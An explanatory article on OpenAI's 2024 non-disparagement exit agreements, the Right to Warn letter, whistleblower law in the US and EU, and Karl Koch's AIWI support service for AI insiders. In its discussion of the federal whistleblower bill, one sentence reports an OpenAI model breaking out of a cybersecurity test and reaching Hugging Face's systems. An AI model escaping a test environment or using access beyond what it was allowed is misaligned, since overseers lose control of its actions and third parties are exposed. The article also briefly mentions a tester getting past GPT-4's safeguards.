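# Karl Koch's response to OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements and the Right to Warn letter

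## What did OpenAI's exit agreements require, and how were they undone?

Karl Koch co-founded OAISIS, a Berlin non-profit that supports people inside AI companies who want to raise concerns. It has been called the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) since 2025. Koch was already researching what such people need when, in May 2024, the public learned that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, under threat of losing equity they had already earned. He used that episode, and an open letter from AI company employees the following month, to explain and shape his work.

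A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise a company, even truthfully. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids sharing specified information, sometimes including the existence of the agreement itself. A former employee bound only by an ordinary NDA can still call a released product dangerous based on public facts, but doing so is risky for someone who has signed a non-disparagement agreement.

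An insider (a current or former employee or contractor with non-public knowledge of an AI company) can raise a concern through internal channels at the company, external channels such as a government authority, or public channels such as the press. People who have left have mostly lost access to internal channels, so a contract that also bars them from speaking publicly leaves them with the authorities.

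The pressure to sign came from vested equity, which is company shares or share-like units that an employee has already earned. Business Insider put typical OpenAI pay at a $300,000 salary plus about $500,000 a year in "profit participation units", which would make equity more than 60% of the total. OpenAI is a private company, and staff could sell their units only in tender offers, which are occasional sales that the company organised. It could therefore hurt a former employee by cancelling their units or by excluding them from these sales.

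### The terms

The arrangement began at hiring. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024) reproduces the grant terms, which gave departing employees 60 days to sign a "general release of claims" or have their units reduced to zero. Lawyers normally use that phrase for a waiver of the right to sue, so few recruits would have expected it to include a promise of silence. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Mowshowitz quotes, found nobody at OpenAI who had given the line much thought.

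The exit papers that OpenAI (2024) gave departing employees that year went much further. The cover letter repeats the 60-day condition, but paragraph 24 of the release makes the document void unless the employee signs within seven days. Under paragraph 1, all the employee gets in return is to keep their already vested units.

In paragraph 14, the employee agrees not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party about OpenAI or its officers, employees, equity holders and affiliates. The ban has no end date and no exception for true statements, but it covers only statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Piper thought that telling a friend a new OpenAI paper was poor could be a breach. One signatory wrote in reply to the LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) that they had assumed reasonable,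 factual criticism was safe, and later received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. On the wording alone, a critical article looks like a clear breach even if it is accurate, while a remark to a friend looks like a doubtful case.

Paragraph 10 required employees to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever". They could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, but were liable if any of those people disclosed the terms. The promise not to criticise was one of the terms, so employees could not explain why they were quiet.

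Under paragraph 11, a signatory who broke these promises owed OpenAI "all damages" it might incur, with no cap, and OpenAI could also recover the equity and its legal fees. Someone who signed to keep their units could therefore still lose them by speaking out. The same post, *Non-Disparagement Canaries*, also interpreted a promise not to "interfere" with OpenAI's relationships as a ban on anything that might damage its business. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that the clause was only meant to stop people from stealing business relationships. The text supports his reading, since it lists particular relationships (with staff, suppliers, investors and so on) and contains no general duty to protect the company's value.

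Piper's second report, published by Vox on 22 May 2024, described how OpenAI used these papers. In two cases the documents expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to review them, a representative insisted on the deadline. Another, who wanted two more weeks, was told that not signing "could impact your equity". A third declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new documents with a different threat, that he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" unless he signed. For someone holding units in a private company, that exclusion comes close to cancellation, though OpenAI could still truthfully say it had taken nothing away.

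Both threats had some basis in the incorporation papers of the company that held the equity. The papers allowed OpenAI to choose who could take part in tender offers, and to reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion".

Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". A lawyer who drafts such contracts defended more of the package, telling Mowshowitz that people who receive equity should expect a non-disparagement clause (*OpenAI: Fallout*, 2024). But this lawyer thought it wrong to use a release of claims to impose a secret lifelong gag, and called the seven-day limit highly unusual, since 21 days would be more typical.

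### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, left the company in April 2024. He wrote online that he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that is generally smarter than humans). He confirmed publicly that he had declined to sign the exit papers and believed he had given up his equity by refusing.

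His account drew wide attention in mid-May, when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in the same week. Leike's first statement was two words long, and outsiders wondered why former staff said so little. On 17 May, Kelsey Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, attributed their reticence to the exit agreement, which she had seen. It forbade departing staff to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or even to acknowledge the NDA. She cited Kokotajlo as someone who had given up money to avoid signing it.

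By refusing to sign, Kokotajlo risked losing equity that made up 85% of his family's net worth, according to Mowshowitz. Estimates of the equity's value run from $1.7 million to $2 million, which implies total family wealth of roughly $2 million to $2.35 million, with only about $300,000 to $350,000 not at risk. Refusing preserved only his freedom to criticise OpenAI, because he remained under his ordinary duty of confidentiality.

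Mowshowitz overstated the case when he wrote that everyone before Kokotajlo had signed. Holden Karnofsky, a former board member, reported that he had not signed, and *Non-Disparagement Canaries* names several former staff who either did not sign or never received the agreement. Kokotajlo stood out because he refused with a fortune at stake and then talked about it.

### The reversal

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told her that, as they understood it, this was a change of policy. When asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied that the statement "reflects reality".

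On 18 May, Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised. He acknowledged a provision about "potential equity cancellation" in the exit documents, repeated that OpenAI had never used it, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had caught it about a month earlier.

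Vox challenged these accounts by pointing to executives' signatures on the documents. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the head of personnel, had signed a separation letter that made keeping the units conditional on a release. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release, and Altman had signed the incorporation papers on 10 April 2023.

Kwon's letter stated the threat plainly, which makes it hard to believe he was unaware of it. Altman's signature proves that he approved a document granting these powers, but not that he had read the clauses or knew how the personnel department was using them. Mowshowitz finds ignorance implausible because clauses this unusual are not added to contracts as a matter of routine. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked about the contradiction. Fortune (2025) quotes a later court declaration by Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its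 rival Anthropic, accusing Altman of lying to employees about his knowledge of and involvement in OpenAI's practices. This is one person's sworn allegation, and Altman maintains that he did not know.

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI claimed that it noticed the problem in February and began changing the documents in April, but Piper had found the old language in papers dated 29 April.

On 22 May OpenAI announced that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". The exception covers people who had negotiated for OpenAI to promise not to criticise them either. In a memo to former staff, which CNBC saw and Mowshowitz quotes, the company wrote that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not the person had signed. On those terms, Kokotajlo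 should have kept his vested units despite refusing to sign.

It is unclear whether the memo legally freed anyone. Some recipients read that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which describes a present intention and leaves the contract in place. Others read that OpenAI "is releasing" them from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation provisions, which is firmer but covers less, because it does not mention the secrecy clause. One person who had worked there in 2017 noticed that they were now free to criticise OpenAI but apparently still forbidden to mention that they had ever been bound. They asked the personnel department for permission to talk about it, and got it. The memo's form also raised doubt, because under paragraph 19 of the 2024 release only a writing signed by both parties can change the agreement, and the memo was an email from one side.

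Around 1 June 2024, *Non-Disparagement Canaries* found more than 500 people who may have signed and five, or about 1%, who had publicly confirmed their release. These figures don't reliably show how many people were still bound. The 500 came from an incomplete list of former staff, some of whom turned out never to have signed, and the five didn't include people who received the email but saw no reason, or no safe way, to announce it.

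OpenAI's May statements did not promise to let critics sell their units in tender offers. In June, the company changed its rules so that former employees could sell on the same terms as current ones, according to TenderOffer.co's *OpenAI changes secondary stock sale rules, treats ex-staffers equally* (2024), which summarises a CNBC report.

None of this affected ordinary confidentiality obligations. The signatory who had thought factual criticism was safe ranked confidentiality agreements among the biggest obstacles to speaking, along with AI companies' informal power over researchers and their colleagues, and a wish to stay neutral. Financial penalties for disparagement had never influenced this person's decisions. This is only one person's account, and they had already sold their equity, but it suggests that much of the silence would continue without the non-disparagement clause.

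### The complaint to the SEC and the senators' letters

One or more anonymous whistleblowers then took the dispute outside the company by filing a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* that his firm filed the complaint and followed it on 1 July 2024 with a letter urging the SEC's chairman to investigate at once. The Washington Post made the letter public on 13 July.

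The legal theory does not depend on whether AI is dangerous. It rests on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which, as Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) summarises it, prohibits anyone from impeding a person who wants to communicate directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. The whistleblowers' lawyers alleged four breaches:

- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
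- Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep secret agreements that themselves broke securities law.
- Staff had to give up the financial rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

The 2024 release supports some of these allegations better than others. Paragraph 12 requires the chief operating officer's written consent before an employee discloses proprietary information. But paragraph 5 says that nothing in the agreement stops an employee from giving information to any state or federal agency, which weakens the first two allegations, at least for this document. The release gives much stronger support to the allegation about waiving rewards, because in paragraphs 5 and 20 the employee gives up any money from a government proceeding. The complaint also relied on its own exhibits, and other OpenAI contracts may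 have been worse.

The May reversal also did not resolve the matter. In its first case of this kind, in 2015, the SEC penalised the contractor KBR even though the company had agreed to correct its wording and contact the employees who had signed.

Meanwhile, in a letter of 22 July (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024), five senators asked Altman to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and to commit to removing any other provision that could penalise critics, such as exclusion from tender offers. Kwon replied on 31 July. NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* reported a pledge not to enforce the agreements except where they were mutual. Kwon did not give the second commitment, and instead repeated that OpenAI would not cancel vested equity.

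The next day, Senator Charles Grassley (2024) requested copies of the revised agreements, the number of SEC investigations OpenAI had faced since 2023, and the number of times employees had asked the company for permission to disclose information to federal authorities. The last request concerned the central complaint, since a rule that protects direct contact with the SEC makes little sense if employees must first ask their employer. OpenAI responded in the press that its whistleblower policy protected the right to go to any government agency, and that it had voided the non-disparagement provisions in May and updated its documents. Grassley's staff had already asked for those documents twice in July but had not received them, according to the Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), a reprinted Washington Post story.

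The SEC does not appear to have announced any outcome by late 2026, though it can close an inquiry without telling the public. It was still enforcing the rule on 22 May 2026, when, as Morrison Foerster reports, it fined the retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that discouraged senior staff from whistleblowing. ABI's *SEC Investigating Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled* describes a separate SEC investigation into what OpenAI had told its investors, which began before the complaint about the exit agreements.

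## What did the Right to Warn letter ask for, and how was it received?

On 4 June 2024, about two weeks after OpenAI announced that it would drop the non-disparagement clauses from its exit agreements, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories wanted every advanced AI company, not just OpenAI, to let its staff warn about risks. They also objected to ordinary confidentiality agreements, which OpenAI had left in place.

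Eleven of the thirteen signatories came from OpenAI. The four who still worked there all signed anonymously, as did two of the seven who had left. The five who gave their names were Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The two signatories from Google DeepMind were Ramana Kumar, who had left, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously been at Anthropic. Nanda was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI #8*, Nanda said that he had nothing to warn about at his own employers, and that he had signed partly to make clear that the problem was not confined to OpenAI.

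Kokotajlo and Ziegler organised the letter, according to an Associated Press report cited in AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. Three prominent AI researchers outside the companies, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed it but are not among the thirteen signatories. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who represented the group without pay, is not among them either. He had approached Kokotajlo after reading about OpenAI's exit agreements in Vox.

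### The argument

The signatories began with risks that AI companies, governments and other experts had already acknowledged. These ranged from deeper inequality and misinformation to losing control of autonomous AI systems, which they thought could end in human extinction. They hoped that scientists, policymakers and the public could help to reduce these risks, but only the companies knew in detail what their systems could do, how well their safeguards worked and how likely various harms were.

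The signatories did not trust the companies to share this information voluntarily, because avoiding oversight was profitable. Companies had only weak duties to inform governments and none to inform the public. The signatories also doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would help. They named no company, but the phrase fits OpenAI, where a non-profit board controlled a commercial subsidiary. That board had dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days. Wainwright, who left OpenAI the same month the letter came out, said his faith in the non-profit structure had "significantly waned".

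That left employees as some of the few people who could hold the companies to account. Hilton gave the example of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a set of commitments on testing its models for dangerous capabilities, which he considered well drafted. If managers gave the testing team too little time, the team could complain only to the company that had set the deadline, and outsiders would have no good way of finding out.

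The signatories said that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They also said that ordinary whistleblower law offered little help, because it focuses on illegal activity and many AI risks were not yet regulated. Some of them feared retaliation.

The statement about confidentiality was too strong for at least one contract, since OpenAI's 2024 exit release expressly allowed people to give information to government agencies. But that permission is less useful if people can be fired for reporting, and the legal argument was about protection from dismissal.

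### The four principles

The signatories asked companies for voluntary commitments and did not propose a law. Each company would promise to:

1. neither make nor enforce agreements that ban criticism over risk-related concerns, and not punish such criticism by hindering anyone's vested economic benefits;
2. set up a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former staff to take risk-related concerns to its board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation with relevant expertise;
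3. support a culture of open criticism, in which the same people may raise concerns about its technology with any of those bodies or with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property;
4. not retaliate against current or former staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The first principle covers more than cancelled equity, because a company that excluded a critic from a tender offer would also be "hindering" a vested benefit. But the principle protects only risk-related criticism, so a company could still ban complaints about pay or management. In the second principle, "verifiably" means that employees could check for themselves that nobody can identify them.

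The fourth principle, the most contentious, comes with conditions. The signatories accepted that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once a company had an adequate anonymous process for reaching its board, regulators and an independent organisation, staff should use it first. Until then, employees "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public". This gives companies a reason to create such a process, because without one their staff could go straight to the public.

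The letter does not specify who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. The third principle includes an exception for trade secrets, but the fourth does not. Because the last sentence refers to reporting "concerns", it is unclear whether someone at a company with no process could publish confidential documents immediately or could only describe what worried them.

### Responses and objections

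OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, told the New York Times that the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and would keep engaging with governments and civil society. She also pointed to a Safety and Security Committee created in late May and the Integrity Line, an anonymous staff hotline opened in April. In her statement, she neither accepted nor rejected the four principles. A Google spokesman declined to comment.

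In July, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing non-disparagement terms from its severance agreements since 1 June and would not enforce the existing ones. The removals began three days before the letter, so the May scandal is a more likely cause than the letter.

The sharpest criticism came from Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who told the signatories they were making "a serious error". He wanted some form of whistleblower protection, but thought the letter's version would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose confidential information, and that such disclosures could be dangerous. He also thought it endangered an informal bargain in which company leaders had tolerated, and even supported, staff who talked publicly about AI catastrophe, as long as they did not leak. If safety staff claimed a right to leak, he argued, product teams would stop inviting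 them to sensitive meetings.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that this didn't have to happen. Her colleagues included her in launch discussions, knowing that her ethical concerns could delay or stop a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience is good evidence that people who object inside a company can keep their colleagues' trust, but weaker evidence about people who might publish confidential material, which was Achiam's main worry.

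Saunders and Ziegler defended the principle as a way to get companies to create a reporting procedure that people would use. Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI was unlikely to create one unless it faced consequences for not doing so, and he rejected the description "carte blanche". But he thought the principle went too far, because no promise of non-retaliation would be credible and the threat of leaks would do a lot of damage. He preferred that companies adopt the other three principles, and that an insider facing an extreme danger break the rules and accept the consequences. Even then, he thought it reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blacklist that person.

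Achiam overlooks the conditions attached to the fourth principle, but how much they limit employees depends on who applies them. If employees judge for themselves when a process has failed, they do have much of the discretion he described.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) complained instead that the group offered few details of any danger. In the New York Times article that accompanied the letter, Kokotajlo's only specific allegation concerned Microsoft, which some staff suspected of adding an updated GPT-4 to Bing before testing it properly. Microsoft denied this. The newsletter acknowledged that the signatories' agreements might have forbidden them to say more. The criticism also matters less because the letter asked for ways to report danger rather than reporting one, and Nanda signed it without having any concern to raise.

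Saunders gave more detail three months later, in testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 17 September. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) describes long periods at OpenAI when security weaknesses would have let him, or hundreds of other engineers, bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He also accused OpenAI of repeatedly putting deployment ahead of rigorous testing. His old team, the Superalignment group, no longer existed, and he said its leaders, Sutskever and Leike, had resigned after struggling to get resources.

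This is one former employee's account, but it shows that an insider can report a serious security problem without publishing anything that would help a thief. Saunders asked Congress to give insiders a clear point of contact and legal protection, and to require outside testing of AI systems. He attached the letter to his testimony.

### Was the letter right about the law?

Koch and four co-authors took up the legal argument in June 2025 in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson et al., 2025). They found that the United States had dedicated federal whistleblower laws for aviation, nuclear power, mining and food safety, but none for AI. Forty-four states restrict dismissals that violate public policy, but courts have required the whistleblower to identify a specific law that the employer broke. New York is an exception because its law also covers serious and specific risks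 to public health or safety.

Securities law offers a way round the problem, and the people who complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements also used it. A company that breaks its public safety promises may have misled its investors, which is illegal. But as Wilson and colleagues point out, this doesn't protect employees of a company that made no such promises. The signatories were therefore broadly right about American law in 2024, with exceptions that few AI employees could rely on.

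The paper is less reliable on OpenAI's reversal, which it presents as a result of the letter even though the reversal came first.

The co-authors wanted Congress to protect reports of illegal conduct, significant risks to public welfare and broken public commitments, whether made to an employer or the government. They wanted the protection to cover contractors, interns, board members and unpaid advisers. They would have let whistleblowers give trade secrets to oversight bodies but not to the public, a narrower request than the letter's fourth principle. They also doubted that whistleblowing often conflicts with protecting trade secrets, because an insider can usually report that a safety test found a serious danger without revealing how the company built the model.

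California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI systems, in September 2025. The law protects some warnings about dangers that break no other law, but the danger must meet a high threshold. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put it at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that reduced the number of people who qualify. AIWI, however, praises the law for requiring only a reasonable belief, shifting the burden of proof towards the employer and allowing courts to intervene before a case ends.

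SB 53 remains in force in late 2026, but Congress could override it. A House proposal from June would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and a Senate draft from September would also displace them (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither appears to have passed.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would come closer to filling the gap the signatories identified. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who tell their employer, a regulator, law enforcement or Congress about a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back with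 double back pay.

Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the difference with a recent incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen this and warned the government could not be sure of protection under current law, but would have a much stronger case under the bill.

The bill's protection would be uncertain. According to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) that Koch co-wrote, the bill protects warnings about a danger only if the company has failed "to appropriately respond" to it. No other federal whistleblower law contains that condition, and an employer could cite a token response as a defence. Courts might interpret the condition generously, since the bill requires only a reasonable belief from the employee, but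 nobody would know until the first cases.

The co-authors found two further gaps in the bill that are relevant to what happened at OpenAI. The bill would stop a company from enforcing an NDA against someone who has already made a protected report, but it would not stop the company from imposing a gag in the first place. They want a ban modelled on the SEC rule against impeding whistleblowers. The bill also does not mention equity, so a court would have to decide whether an employee in Kokotajlo's position could recover it.

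The bill has made little progress. LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, updated in June 2026, still listed the bill's referral to a Senate committee in May 2025 as the latest action. That same month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence policy bill. Neither version appears to have become law by early December 2026.

In the European Union, the Whistleblowing Directive of 2019 already protected people who report breaches of EU law in many fields. Since 2 August 2026 it has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act, according to a guide by Koivula and Koch. The EU postponed some other parts of the Act, but WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the European AI Office gained its enforcement powers over makers of general-purpose models on that date. Protection under the directive still depends mainly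 on a breach of law, but this is less of a problem under the AI Act, which imposes duties on AI companies that American federal law does not.

The AI Office also runs an anonymous reporting tool, with a secure inbox through which officials can ask follow-up questions. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office must confirm receipt within seven working days and normally report on any action within three months. This is close to the anonymous route to a regulator that the signatories wanted. However, AIWI's guide to the tool warns that protection from retaliation applies to people whose contracts fall under EU law. A researcher in San Francisco on a Californian contract could send a report but could not count on the directive if OpenAI dismissed them for it.

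European law also protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when there is an urgent public interest or a risk of retaliation. The American bill does not address public disclosure, and Gitau and colleagues proposed in July 2026 that it should. Their proposal would protect insiders who had already reported a problem and seen no adequate action within a reasonable time. It would also protect insiders who reasonably believed that the danger was imminent and serious, or that official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or the hiding of evidence.

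This proposal closely resembles the letter's fourth principle and goes beyond the protection for internal and government reports that Koch had sought a year earlier. It also partly addresses Achiam's concerns, because a court could test whether the insider's belief was reasonable. But the proposal excludes only classified information and does not mention trade secrets, so his concern about publishing a company's confidential material would remain.

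## What did Koch and OAISIS draw from the events of 2024?

Koch's proposals on American law came out of a project he had begun before the OpenAI scandal. He had followed AI safety since 2016, when he did volunteer research for the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that has since closed. He looked for historical cases in which people had sped up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that create it. He then worked as a management consultant in Hong Kong and started a software business. In *Karl Koch*, a profile by CEMS, the business-school alliance where he studied, he says he had expected advanced AI to take longer and thought management skills would be useful once the field turned from theory to practice.

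ChatGPT's release in late 2022 changed Koch's mind about the timing. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an August 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he told Nathan Labenz that by mid-2023 he was looking for ways to make AI development more transparent. He started from the problem of competition between companies. A developer can be more careful if it trusts its rivals to keep their promises about speed and safety, but outsiders can't check those promises, so a careful company risks losing ground to one that cheats. Employees often can check, and if they can safely report a broken promise, rivals have more reason to believe the promises that remain.

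By Koch's account, the revelations of 2024 made an existing project more urgent. He thought at first that he might be too early, because OpenAI had only just set up its Superalignment team and the outlook seemed good. He decided to speed up after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and the main research began in early 2024. OpenAI then dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had taken security concerns to the board, and Koch understands that this was part of the reason. Kokotajlo then refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, the Right to Warn letter came out, and Koch recalls that the topic became "a lot hotter".

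This is Koch's recollection from a year later. Neither he nor OAISIS appears to have made a public statement in May or June 2024. The earliest is a press release of 12 December 2024, OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024), which refers to "a year of research". This supports his claim that he started before the scandal, but it also comes from his own organisation.

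Koch runs the organisation with Maximilian Nebl, who is responsible for its technology and security. Whistleblower Netzwerk, a much older German non-profit, hosts it. The organisation changed its name in mid-2025. Wilson and colleagues still called it OAISIS in June, but *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a post from late July, calls it "AIWI, formerly OAISIS".

### A second opinion before a decision

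The December press release announced Third Opinion, a free service that puts insiders' anonymous questions to independent experts. The release cites the Right to Warn letter as evidence that insiders need support, and quotes William Saunders, who signed the letter, recommending OAISIS as a source of independent guidance. Koch later said that OAISIS had developed the service with one of the 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers, whom he did not name.

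The service addresses a problem that the letter largely passed over. The signatories wanted employees to be free to report risks, and wrote as if employees would recognise them. Koch kept meeting insiders who weren't sure whether what they had seen was a risk. He argued that someone who sees an obvious crime knows roughly what to do, but that much of AI development has no accepted standard of conduct. One example is internal deployment, where a company uses a powerful model in its own work before outsiders have tested it. He asked Labenz to imagine a researcher who is puzzled by something inside a model and has to explain it to a state attorney general.

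AIWI's *Third Opinion* sets out the process, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The insider writes a question that contains no confidential information and gives no clue to their identity or employer.
2. They submit it over Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from, to AIWI's own server in Germany. AIWI stores no email addresses, so the insider has to log back in to look for replies.
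3. AIWI's staff help to sharpen the question, usually on an anonymous call with the camera off.
4. The insider and the staff choose experts together. The experts must have no meaningful connection to the insider's organisation, and see the question only after they accept confidentiality terms.
5. AIWI passes on the answers, then any follow-up questions.
6. The insider decides what to do, which may be nothing. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity.

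AIWI illustrates this with a fictional employee, Tom, whose company does not publish the results of its safety and capability tests. Tom first asks a yes-or-no question, whether his lab should publish them. After the call, the question becomes what considerations should decide the matter, when a company would be right not to publish, and what other leading labs have done. Three researchers answer over about three weeks, and Tom can then compare their answers with facts about his company that the researchers never learn.

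OAISIS also used the OpenAI scandal as an example when it launched the service. An employee in that position could have asked which non-disparagement terms are standard in Silicon Valley and which would be unacceptable or illegal, especially in an exit agreement. AIWI's current version of the question also mentions vested equity.

If Third Opinion had existed in April 2024, someone leaving OpenAI could have put this question to it. They could not have mentioned a seven-day deadline or "profit participation units", because a colleague would have recognised the company from those details. An employment lawyer could still have told them, as lawyers later told Vox and Mowshowitz, that some kind of non-disparagement clause is normal, that a threat to vested equity is not, and that people usually get longer than a week to sign.

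But the answer might have come too late. AIWI warns that gathering opinions can take several weeks, although it will try to go faster if necessary, and OpenAI had refused to give one employee a second week. A lawyer for the employee could also have read the contract in confidence, which Third Opinion's experts cannot do. The service looks better suited to technical questions like Tom's, where few lawyers would know the answer and the people who do may work for a competitor.

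### Is this the independent body that the letter asked for?

The letter's second principle included a "verifiably anonymous" way to reach an independent expert organisation. OAISIS does not appear to have presented Third Opinion as that organisation, but comparing the two helps show what the service does not do.

Third Opinion is independent of the AI companies and does not need their cooperation. It recruits experts for each question, but doesn't guarantee that it will find any or that their answers will be right. Its anonymity is partly verifiable because it runs on GlobaLeaks, open-source software that security specialists regularly test for weaknesses. Users still have to trust AIWI to run the software properly. AIWI acknowledges that it cannot guarantee anyone's safety, partly because many weak points are on the user's device.

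The larger difference is that the signatories wanted a way to raise concerns, while Third Opinion only helps people decide whether they have one. It cannot accept confidential disclosures, so it has no evidence to investigate or put before a board or a regulator. At the launch, OAISIS also warned that a court could force it to hand over any conversation it had not yet deleted. Keeping secrets out of the questions reduces the harm if that happens, but the experts can then say less.

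AIWI has since added support for insiders who are still worried after getting an expert opinion. According to its July 2026 home page, *Supporting frontier AI employees to raise concerns*, AIWI can introduce them to whistleblower lawyers, who can receive confidential information under legal privilege but have no authority over the AI company. Where the law allows, AIWI also puts the experts in touch with the lawyers, because insiders had told Koch they doubted that a lawyer would understand the problem. It offers help with finding money for legal costs. Neither the interview nor AIWI's description of Third Opinion gives the number of people who have used the service, so its practical effect is hard to judge.

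Labenz offered his own experience as an argument for Third Opinion. In late 2022 he tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release and found he could easily get past the safety measures. The staff he dealt with would not answer his questions. He asked friends in AI safety whether he was right to worry, and one suggested going to the board. After he spoke to a board member, OpenAI removed him from the testing programme, saying he had talked to outsiders. He believes the service would have spared him that accusation.

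Labenz may be right, but GPT-4 was still secret, so he could have asked the experts only a general question about how a company should test a new model. They could not have told him whether GPT-4 was dangerous. He is also not a neutral witness, because he has donated to AIWI and volunteered for it. His story does support Koch's view that insiders need help with judgement. When OpenAI released ChatGPT a few weeks later, he concluded that the company's controls were better than its silence had led him to believe.

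### What still holds insiders back

OpenAI's decision to drop its non-disparagement clauses left most of these difficulties in place. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* quotes the legal publication Lawfare, which pointed out that any other AI company could still propose similar contracts. Koch is at least as concerned with obstacles that exist without such a contract. In the interview he gave early results from an anonymous survey of insiders:

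- About half had little confidence in their own ability to judge risks.
- None was confident that the government would understand a report from them and act on it.
- More than 90% did not know of any organisation that supports whistleblowers.
- Some 55% worked for companies that say they have a whistleblowing policy, but did not know that it existed or where to find it.

Koch did not say how many people responded. The percentages would fit as few as 11 respondents, since six out of 11 is 55% and ten out of 11 is 91%. Even if 11 randomly chosen insiders all distrusted the government, almost a quarter of all insiders could still trust it, at the 95% confidence level. Koch noticed that senior staff seemed less sure of their judgement than junior staff, but he cautioned that the sample might be too small to support this pattern.

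The sample was also not random. AIWI sent a separate link for each company through its own network and directly to people it knew of, then invited any insider to take part. It collected no names, which protected respondents but made it harder to confirm that those who answered the public call worked where they said. People who hear about a survey from a whistleblowing organisation may well be unusually worried about their employers or sceptical of official channels, so the survey is good evidence that such doubts exist inside AI companies but not of how common they are. The same bias makes the finding on support organisations more convincing, because these people should be more likely than their colleagues to have heard of one.

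Respondents' written comments are in some ways more useful. Wilson and colleagues quote an employee who had not known of any government channel and believed that using one would have breached the confidentiality agreements they had signed. It isn't clear what this person had signed, but anyone who believed this about OpenAI's 2024 exit release was mistaken, because the release expressly allowed reports to government agencies. People can evidently stay silent because they think a contract forbids more than it does.

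In August 2026, Sayidali, Koch and colleagues made the same point about NDAs in general, citing a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The report found that sweeping NDAs discourage people from reporting even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know the agreements are unenforceable. Deleting a clause also does little for employees who never understood what it prohibited.

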